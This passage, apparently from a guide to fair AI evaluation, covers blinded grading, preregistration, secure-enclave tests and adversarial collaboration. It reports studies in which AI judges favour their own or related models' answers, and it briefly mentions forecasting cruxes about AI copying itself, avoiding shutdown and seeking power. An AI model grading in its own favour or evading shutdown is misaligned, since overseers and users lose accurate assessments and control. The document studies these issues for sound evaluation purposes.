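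Hiding names should matter most when graders have to use judgement, for example to rate how helpful an answer is, and matter little when a program checks whether some code runs. Evaluators have to hide the names before grading starts because, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably remove the bias afterwards.

### Running a blinded comparison

Suppose a company wants its staff to compare its chatbot's answers with a rival's.

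1. **Strip the answers.** Someone who won't grade removes the names, deletes any phrase in which a chatbot mentions its maker, and puts all the answers in the same plain format.
2. **Randomise the order.** Software decides which answer appears first in each pair.
3. **Insert repeats.** Graders see some pairs twice without warning. If they often change their minds, small differences between the chatbots mean little.
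4. **Ask for guesses.** After grading, staff guess which company's chatbot wrote each answer.
5. **Unseal at the end.** Someone outside the team keeps the list of sources until the grades are final and the analyst has fixed the calculation.

The guesses matter because graders may recognise a chatbot without its name. Suppose the two chatbots are equally good, but staff recognise their own firm's answers 60% of the time and are then 15 percentage points more likely to prefer them. Their chatbot will win 50 + 0.6 × 15 = 59% of the comparisons, and the rival will win 41%. In Arena's rating system, that is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(59 ÷ 41), or about 63 points.

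Staff who recognise 60% of the answers and guess at random on the rest will identify the source correctly 80% of the time. The recognition rate is twice the share of sources identified correctly, minus one. If removing identifying clues more thoroughly lowered that share to 55%, the recognition rate would be 10% and the false lead would shrink to about 10 points. This calculation can mislead if one chatbot is better, because staff who assume that the better answer came from their own chatbot will guess well without recognising anything.

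### AI graders and their own answers

AI graders can also recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries without saying who had written them. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, the rates at which they chose their own added up to more than 100%, so at least one was not judging on quality alone.

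Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference increased as recognition improved. The researchers also labelled summaries with the wrong author. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring the summary labelled with their own name, so removing names is worthwhile even when the grader is a machine. Llama 2 and the other set of articles showed no clear effect.

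A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations with mathematics, factual and programming questions that had checkable answers. They looked at pairs in which only one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics question, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

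Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that made the mistake. Suppose its own answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 96, and in 86% of the other four, it will be correct about 96.5% of the times it chooses itself. A company could truthfully advertise that figure even though its grader misses most of its own errors.

Even the 86% does not prove favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer and asking the judge again. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. On one set of open-ended questions, a small Qwen model favoured its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time,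 but only 4.9 percentage points remained after the control.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments, and about half of the results lost their statistical significance. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, although its abstract uses that number for a different quantity. Some of the bias remained, including 11.9 points for a larger Qwen model and 22.9 points for one of Google's Gemma models. Uncertainty still makes a judge grade poorly, but the resulting mistakes don't particularly favor the judge's own maker.

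### Judges and related models

Some leaderboards exclude the judge from the ranking so that it cannot favour itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that this is not enough, because judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

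In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges favor answers from related models, using four families of downloadable models and letting no judge grade its own answers. They compared how often different judges preferred the same family's answers. Checking only whether each judge preferred its own family's answers to those of other families made the Yi judge look unbiased, but only because Yi's answers were the weakest.

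| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The average difference of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard with an AI judge. Better answers probably don't explain it, since the effect did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for blinded human grades. The bias may arise partly because judges can predict related models' wording more easily, as adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%. If so, removing names will do little to stop it.

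Training can create a similar relationship between models from different companies, because developers often train one model on another's output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured models trained this way. The average score was 19.3% when the training text came from a model that had itself been trained on the judge's output, with the same instructions used at both stages. It was 8.9% when the text came from another model in the judge's series, and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family. A company that uses a seemingly unrelated judge therefore needs to know where the training data came from. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in judges of images, with models built on Qwen favouring one another in 9 of 12 pairings.

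### Which countermeasures work

Small changes of wording can help hide from a judge which answer is its own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their answers less often and were less likely to choose their own wrong answers. People who compared 500 of the original and altered answers found them equally good, so the synonyms had not simply made the answers worse.

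Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite the competitor's answer in the judge's own style, expecting the more thorough disguise to reduce self-preference further, but self-preference rose. With no difference in style left, the judges chose by content and picked the answer they agreed with. Blinding can hide who wrote an answer, but a judge that is wrong about the question will still mark down a correct answer.

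Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length first, but Roytburg and colleagues, using a stricter control, found only limited evidence of this.

A second model can check the judge's work, but it should come from another family. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested this on biases such as deference to a claimed authority, but did not test self-preference. A checker from the judge's own family raised accuracy on the authority test from 66.5% to 74%. A checker from another family did better on three of the four biases tested.

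Showing each pair in both orders is essential. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half the time, so position must have influenced the choices. Averaging the two orders cancels this bias, but it turns every reversed pair into a tie, which discards more than half of the verdicts.

A panel with one judge from each model family spreads the favouritism evenly. Using a different mix of judges changed 18.5% of the results. But the balanced panel matched the human graders' agreed verdict only 57.1% of the time, so it is fairer but not necessarily accurate. Companies that rely on such a panel should still have people grade a sample.

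### Hiding the questions from the developer

An evaluator who tests a company's model over the internet has to send the secret questions to the company's computers. The company can promise not to store the questions, but they may still end up in training data by accident. The company could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but these are valuable and easy to copy. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a test.

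A *secure enclave* offers a way round this. It is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. A test in an enclave has five main steps:

1. One party, usually through a cloud company, starts the enclave.
2. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and both parties check that it matches the software they agreed on.
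3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can keep parts of its code secret, but those parts may use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. When both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried out this method with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the software, using an old public model and a public set of biology questions. In August 2026 Google and its partners used it with confidential material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate benchmark prompts about safety that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

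The protection was weaker than the announcement suggested. Isaac, Messing and Lum wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, disclose that some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to approved functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to check it, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint.

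Data in an enclave stays secret as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together to break in. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model, Gemini. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, and nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts. Still, a cloud company with no stake in Gemini would have been a better host.

"Double-blind" is also a misleading name for the exercise. In a medical trial, the term usually means neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received which treatment, but AVERI's staff knew they were grading Gemini. The enclave hid the questions and the weights, which guards against training on the test but not against favouritism in grading. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the 2024 rehearsal as "mutual secrecy", which is more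 accurate. To blind the graders, AVERI could have mixed in answers from other models and removed the names.

Keeping the questions secret does not prevent selective reporting either. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public never saw a safety score for Gemini.

### Where blinding reaches its limits

A company's staff may use its chatbot every day and know its stock phrases, usual answer length and way of refusing requests. Plain formatting won't hide all of this, and heavy rewriting may change the quality of the answers. Graders who rarely use either of the products being compared are a better choice, and asking them to guess which product wrote each answer will show whether they recognise it anyway.

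Sometimes the source is part of what the grader has to judge. Graders in the BBC and EBU study did not see the assistants' names, but they had to know which broadcaster's articles an answer drew on to decide whether it represented those articles fairly. A tester checking whether a chatbot is honest about its maker's products also cannot hide the maker's name. Removing formatting to hide a system's identity causes a similar problem, since a clear table may be the most useful part of an answer about tax rates.

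The tester can give one group of graders the answers with the formatting removed and another group the originals. If a chatbot leads only with the originals, graders may prefer its presentation or recognise the chatbot from it. Putting the rival's answers in the same layout would help show which.

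## Fixing the plan before the results are seen

A company whose chatbot loses a blinded comparison can still drop some questions, switch to a measure on which its chatbot does better, or keep the result to itself. *Preregistration* makes this harder. Before seeing any results, the tester publishes a dated plan for the test and its analysis, so readers can later compare the plan with the report. In a *registered report*, a journal's reviewers also assess the plan before the data exist, and the journal agrees at that stage to publish the study whatever it finds.

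| Choice | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the questions, measure or margin after seeing results | Visible to anyone who compares plan and report | Reviewers check the report against the plan |
| Weak rival or easy tasks | Still open | Reviewers can ask for changes before the test |
| Burying a bad result | Still open, but the registry shows that a study is missing | Mostly closed |
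| Running the test privately first | Still open | Still open |

### The evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). The American trial registry opened in 2000, and registration then became standard for such trials.

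Chance would almost never produce such a large fall, but other things changed besides registration. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may already have tested the most promising treatments. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a similar drift. Smaller trials published after a very large trial on the same question tended to have less favourable results than those published before it. Comparing the older heart trials' reports with their original protocols would be a more direct test, because it would show how often researchers had changed the main outcome.

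In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of 152 standard psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. They think it plausible that the gap comes from less selective publication and fewer false positives among registered reports. But researchers chose which format to use, and may have used registered reports for ideas they doubted. *Registered Reports*, an early paper arguing for the format, presented it partly as a way to get replications published, and people often replicate findings they suspect are wrong.

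The 96% positive rate in standard papers is suspicious even without the comparison to registered reports. If every hypothesis had been true and every study had had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% of the papers would have been positive, so standard papers were probably selective. The 44% rate in registered reports would be unremarkable, since such studies would produce it if about half the hypotheses were true. But the 52-point gap does not measure how much registration would reduce the problem. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) therefore matched registered reports with similar standard papers, and noted that there was still relatively little evidence that the format worked as intended.

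### Registration in machine learning

Workshops at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, tried registered reports in 2020 and 2021. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, point out that this format needs teams of qualified reviewers, while ordinary preregistration needs only a third party to timestamp a document. They propose preregistering in two stages. Before training a model, researchers record the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare the model with. Before opening the test data, they record the finished model, any changes to the first-stage plan, and whether they have already seen the test data.

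The choice of measure alone can greatly change a result. Hofman and colleagues describe a study that predicted how widely social media posts would spread. A model could predict whether a post would get at least ten reposts with nearly 100% accuracy, because few posts get that many. But it explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts each post got.

Six doctoral students tried the two-stage plan on a survey about teenage depression. Several needed reminders to commit to one option instead of listing things they might try. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described steps that reused the test data, which could have made the next score misleadingly high.

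Several evaluations of language models in 2026 followed registered plans. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers fixed the prompts, pass criteria and grading programs in advance, and their software stopped if a company's server returned a different model version from the one in the plan. The plan for *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, included the text the paper would print if a prediction failed. Nine of its thirteen predictions held exactly as specified.

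*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, shows how a plan fixed in advance helps even when researchers depart from it. The plan excluded empty answers, but the researchers gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4. The change may be sensible, since an empty answer doesn't help a patient. The researchers disclosed that under the original rule, five of the six models would have met the test for harm and GPT-5.2 would not, so readers can see what difference the change made.

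An outside registry is better evidence of when a plan existed than the researchers' own code repository, because a repository's owner can usually alter its dates. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) is in its authors' own repository.

### A seller's trial in Sierra Leone

In autumn 2025, Google tested its Gemini tutor in mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Its partner Fab AI, which led the evaluation, registered the trial with the American Economic Association in September, before lessons with Gemini began (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025), in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*). The registry holds the original *Analysis Plan (AEA Attachment)* and a replacement, Fab AI's *Pre-Analysis Plan*, uploaded in January 2026. The table compares the two plans with *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the report Google and Fab AI published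 that May. Effects are in standard deviations (SD) of test scores.

| | September plan | January plan | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 81 classes, about 4,000 students | 48 classes, about 2,000 students | 48 classes, 1,763 students |
| Main result | Adjusted for earlier test scores | Adjusted and unadjusted, read together | Adjusted: +0.258; unadjusted, in the appendix: +0.216, not significant |
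| Students who left | Emphasise best- and worst-case estimates if the tutor affected who stayed | Give these estimates only if the groups' dropout rates differ by over 10 points | Tutor group more likely to stay, by 2.6 points; no such estimates |
| Effect of actual use | By share of lessons attended | By hours of use | By hours, and for reaching 12 hours |
| Separate areas of mathematics | Not planned | Five | None, because there were too few questions on each |
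| Analysis code | To be published | To be published | None listed in the registry |

Fab AI uploaded the January plan nearly seven weeks after data collection ended. It said it had finalised the plan before getting access to the final test data. Outsiders can't confirm this, but it is plausible because a separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, ran and scored the tests. The new plan also gave more weight to the unadjusted result, which turned out to be less favourable, so someone who had seen the data and wanted to help Google would be very unlikely to have made that change.

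Fab AI had promised to discuss any divergence between the two main results, but the report gives the unadjusted one only in an appendix table, without comment. The adjusted figure is still a reasonable headline because it was the main measure in the September plan, is more precise, and accounts for the Gemini classes starting slightly behind. The tutor probably helped, though the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing (0.027) to a very large gain (0.488).

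The 12-hour result is less convincing. Neither plan included it, yet Ghahramani (2026) advertised it for Google DeepMind as 1.8 to 2.5 years of progress in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. The report puts the gain from reaching 12 hours at 0.380 SD. This is roughly the overall gain divided by the share of students who reached 12 hours (0.258 ÷ 0.69 = 0.37), which amounts to assuming that the other students gained nothing. But the report also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, the measure in the January plan. At that rate, 12 hours would produce a gain of about 0.19 SD, half the advertised effect.

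Both plans included a comparison by grade, which showed a gain of about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but a small loss of 0.078 SD in grade 7. With only 16 grade 7 classes, the loss may not be real, but a school deciding whether to use the tutor with younger students would want to know. The report gives the figures in its appendix, and the announcement omits them. By contrast, both the report and the announcement feature the unplanned finding that students who were already strong in mathematics gained most, which weakens Google's case.

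The registry is not always reliable either. The trial's updated entry, AEA RCT Registry (2026), lists "No" as the answer to whether dropout was related to treatment, although the report's analysis found a small but significant relation.

Registration also helps outsiders notice missing results. Lessons in a sister trial in 100 Indian classrooms were due to end in February 2026 (Valdes Aspillaga and colleagues, 2026, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*). Google has promised to publish its later trials, and anyone can check whether this one appears.

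### A filled-in plan

Suppose a company wants to show that its product, Assistant A, answers questions about building regulations better than a competitor's Assistant B. It could register this plan on 11 January 2027.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Versions and dates | A 3.2 and B 5.0, both on the paid tier customers can buy; test on 1–3 February; stop if either version changes |
| Questions | 2,000, written by two outside building inspectors after registration, 100 on each of 20 parts of the regulations |
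| Prompts and tools | The attached instructions for both; web search on; default settings |
| Attempts | One per question |
| Grader | Two other inspectors, who don't see the assistants' names; a third settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | Drop a question only if both authors, before seeing any answers, agree that it is faulty; retry a failed connection twice, then count the answer as wrong |
| Main measure | A's percentage correct minus B's |
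| Margin | Claim that A is better only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 2 points |
| Earlier tests | Four private runs on 300 practice questions, with scores attached |
| If A fails | Publish all scores and answers by 1 March, on the page reserved for a success |

With 2,000 questions and scores near 70%, the standard error of the gap would be about 1 point, so A would need a measured lead of about 4 points. If A's true lead were 5 points, it would have about an 84% chance of meeting the standard. If A led by 3 points in the test, the company would have to report an inconclusive result, even if a 3-point lead would have been useful in advertising.

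The exclusion rule needs the most care. A rule such as "remove ambiguous questions" would let the company look for ambiguity only in the questions A got wrong.

### When the company has already run the test

Unlike a drug company, which has to treat patients to find out how a trial will end, an AI company can run a test overnight, see that its model wins, and register the plan the next morning as if the test hadn't been run. It could also run ten tests and register only the one its model won, leaving the other nine hidden.

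Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers register a plan now and run it on the next suitable model. To test this, they gave models two tasks where there was nothing to find. One was to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The other was to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. They looked for set-ups that produced a false finding on one model, then checked whether it also appeared on the next model. The false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. In a test they had preregistered, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

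Much of this protection is probably against luck. On the diary task, a finding counted as false if the model chose the second day at least 53 times in 100. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. A set-up that produced a false finding by luck would therefore fail to produce one on the next model about 69% of the time, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues measured. A prompt that strongly pushes every model toward one answer could still produce a false finding on the next model.

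The method suits outside researchers, who would have waited a median of only about ten days for a new model. It works less well for a developer, which can test its own next model long before release.

Writing new questions after registration, as in the plan above, is a better safeguard for a developer. Suppose A and B are equally good on ten topics, and the company privately tries 500 questions on each topic. With a standard error of 2 points, A will lead by about 3 points on its best topic through luck alone. If the company reused the same questions, some of that lead would reappear, but on new questions it would average zero. If A really is better on fire safety, new questions will confirm that, but the result will be evidence only about fire safety.

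A published *hash* can show that a company hasn't changed its sealed questions, but not that it hadn't already run them. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the company publishes the hash with its plan and releases the questions afterwards, anyone can check that they are the same. The company could also publish ten hashes and release only the file on which it did best.

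The strongest option is for a third party to write the questions, keep them secret and run the test on both assistants. The company can then prepare only by guessing the questions. It could still hire several testers and publicise only the most favourable result, so each contract should go on the public register before the test starts.

Testers can also disclose their earlier runs. The plan for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) states that three of the thirteen training runs in one experiment took place before the researchers fixed the plan. The record in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment that found nothing and another that nobody had run. A company could leave runs off such a list, but the list would then be false, and a former employee could expose that.

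### Plans and exploration

One student in Hofman and colleagues' study worried that registration would limit creativity. Another worried that it would have ruled out an earlier project that led to important insights, then realised that the project had been exploratory and had not needed a plan. Researchers can still explore their data freely, provided they label what they find as unplanned.

Plans have drawbacks. The student with the exploratory project registered one way to fill in missing data, thought of a better one during the study, and kept to the original because of the plan. The student could have reported both results, with the planned one first. Registering a plan also doesn't improve a bad measure, and it can commit the tester to using one.

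Unplanned findings can be among the most useful in a study. Google and Fab AI had not planned to ask whether the Gemini tutor helped strong students more, but the answer matters to any school worried about widening the gap between its stronger and weaker students. They could include that comparison in the registered plan for their next trial.

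## Designing the test with the other side

Preregistration still leaves one party to write the plan, and that party can choose tasks that suit it. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who expect opposite results design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to trading critiques and replies. He tried it on a dispute with a critic, Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, along with eight rules for others:

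1. Propose a joint study instead of writing a critique, and consider asking a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
2. Agree on a first test. Each side names results that would change its mind, and the arbiter records the predictions.
3. If the sides disagree about unpublished data, start by repeating that study.
4. Expect the first test to be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
5. Publish one article under all the names, with separate discussions of an agreed length if the sides still disagree.
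6. Give the arbiter control of the data and the right to publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Set deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish.

Mellers and colleagues called the method new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had done much the same in 1988.

### What the first study settled

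The dispute was about a fictional woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make this mistake because they judge by how well Linda fits a stereotype. Hertwig argued that the mistake disappears when people estimate numbers, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. He thought that when the mistake had appeared in such a test, some people had taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group.

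To test this, they added the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that it would remove the mistake, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Each participant estimated the number for only one of the descriptions, so the mistake would show up as a higher average for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Ambiguous "and" | Clearer "and are" |
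|---|---|---|---|
| First: one unrelated job also on the list | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig: nothing else on the list | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman: five other items, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. The study therefore showed that ambiguous wording could not explain every case and that other items on the list made the mistake more likely, but it did not show why they did. Kahneman thought people reason more carefully about a single item. Hertwig pointed out that the extra items had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the estimate for the item worded with "and are", so a researcher could produce or remove the effect by choosing the list.

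Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the mistake again with Linda but found no support for Hertwig's explanation about wording. However, FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a list of replications, records a mixed outcome because a second character, James, produced no effect.

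### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium ran a much larger project to test two theories of consciousness. In global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and the theory's supporters place consciousness mainly at the back of the brain.

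Supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, agreed on the predictions and pass marks with a group of neutral researchers. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. They recorded the brain activity of 256 participants looking at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, using scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

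| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | The front holds it | The back holds it, and the front adds nothing | Both held its category; the front showed little sign of which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it goes | Activity at the back for as long as it stays | None of 655 electrodes at the front showed both bursts as predicted; 25 of 657 at the back tracked the duration |
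| Which areas act in step? | Front and back, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | Neither, on the planned measure |

The most serious problem for workspace theory was the missing second burst, and for the competing theory it was the missing synchrony at the back of the brain. The synchrony result is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, which the competing theory links to the rest of that region.

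The neutral researchers gave no overall verdict, and each side added its own interpretation. Neither side had to abandon its theory. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about brain regions because the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test directly, and they acknowledged that a theorist could revise the claim about regions and keep the core. An AI company could similarly accept a bad result and say its next version has fixed the problem.

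The project's terms did not bind people outside it. In September 2023, before the full results appeared, critics led by Hakwan Lau published a letter attacking integrated information theory. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examine the dispute in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and report that more than 100 academics called the theory pseudoscience. According to The New York Times (2025), the critics argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

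The critics were partly right, since the study's own report says the core is hard to test. But that limitation applies to both theories, and the study produced results that each side had agreed would count against it. Supporters of both have continued to work together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Tononi co-authored, is a plan to test the theories in monkeys and mice.

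### Minds rarely change

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side. Of the 29, 27 said they would do it again, and most rated the work as better than their other research. These ratings are probably too favourable, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied. A company or critic should therefore expect a better test and a narrower dispute, but should not expect the other side to admit it was wrong.

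### The worried and the unworried

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a "concerned" group of 11 specialists and a "skeptic" group of two specialists and nine superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

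| Median | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent over eight weeks | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outthinks people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

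The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Even the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the skeptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited growing public and political attention to AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament, with rewards for good arguments, also barely moved either side.

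The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to only narrow a typical gap in estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The concerned group's other main cruxes were about making AI systems follow human intentions, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

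A good crux is a question to which the two sides expect different answers. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25% and is 90% sure that METR will report a particular finding. She would move to 27% if it did and 7% if it didn't. A skeptic puts the risk at 1%, gives the finding a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them would shrink from 24 points to 21.5 after a finding and to 6.5 without one. If they had thought the finding equally likely, neither would expect the gap to shrink on average.

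Open Philanthropy, which supports work on AI risk, funded the project, and some of its staff referred people to the concerned group. The 25% is therefore a poor guide to what specialists in general believe. The referrals matter less when comparing the before and after estimates, because the same people gave both.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 differ on how fast AI will change the world. *AI 2027* describes AI automating its own research and soon far surpassing people, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. That July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years but found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points on which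 they agreed.

The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI systems would probably soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. The *AI 2027* team thought some benchmark scores were important evidence of how close AI was to automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the scores were much weaker evidence of AI's ability to do real work. Higher scores alone could not settle this dispute, so the two teams said they were developing measures that could distinguish between their forecasts.

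The statement was not a full adversarial collaboration, because it included no test and no result that would count against either side. Many disagreements remained. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first getting it to share their aims.

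Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to a joint test in July 2026. They and their colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and six days to answer them (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The result suited Narayanan and Kapoor, who are known for doubting that AI will soon automate research. They disclosed this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, and had recruited colleagues who did not all share their view. These colleagues disagreed, for example, about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just got stuck on their first approach.

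A mixed team is still a weaker safeguard than a committed opponent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Someone who expected the agents to succeed could have insisted on giving them different tools, choosing reviewers with no approach of their own to defend, and testing more than two cases. The team says it wants adversarial collaborators for future studies.

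### An agreement between a company and a critic

Suppose a company says its assistant gets 6% of questions about tenants' rights wrong, and a tenants' group has published a test in which it got 25% wrong. The two sides could sign this agreement.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Version and interface | The free website, which most tenants use; the same questions through the API on the same days, reported separately; start again if the model changes |
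| Questions | 400 from the company, 400 from the group, and 400 that the arbiter draws at random from a public advice line's records |
| Vetoes | Each side can strike out 20 of the other's questions, with reasons; the assistant answers them anyway, and an appendix gives the results |
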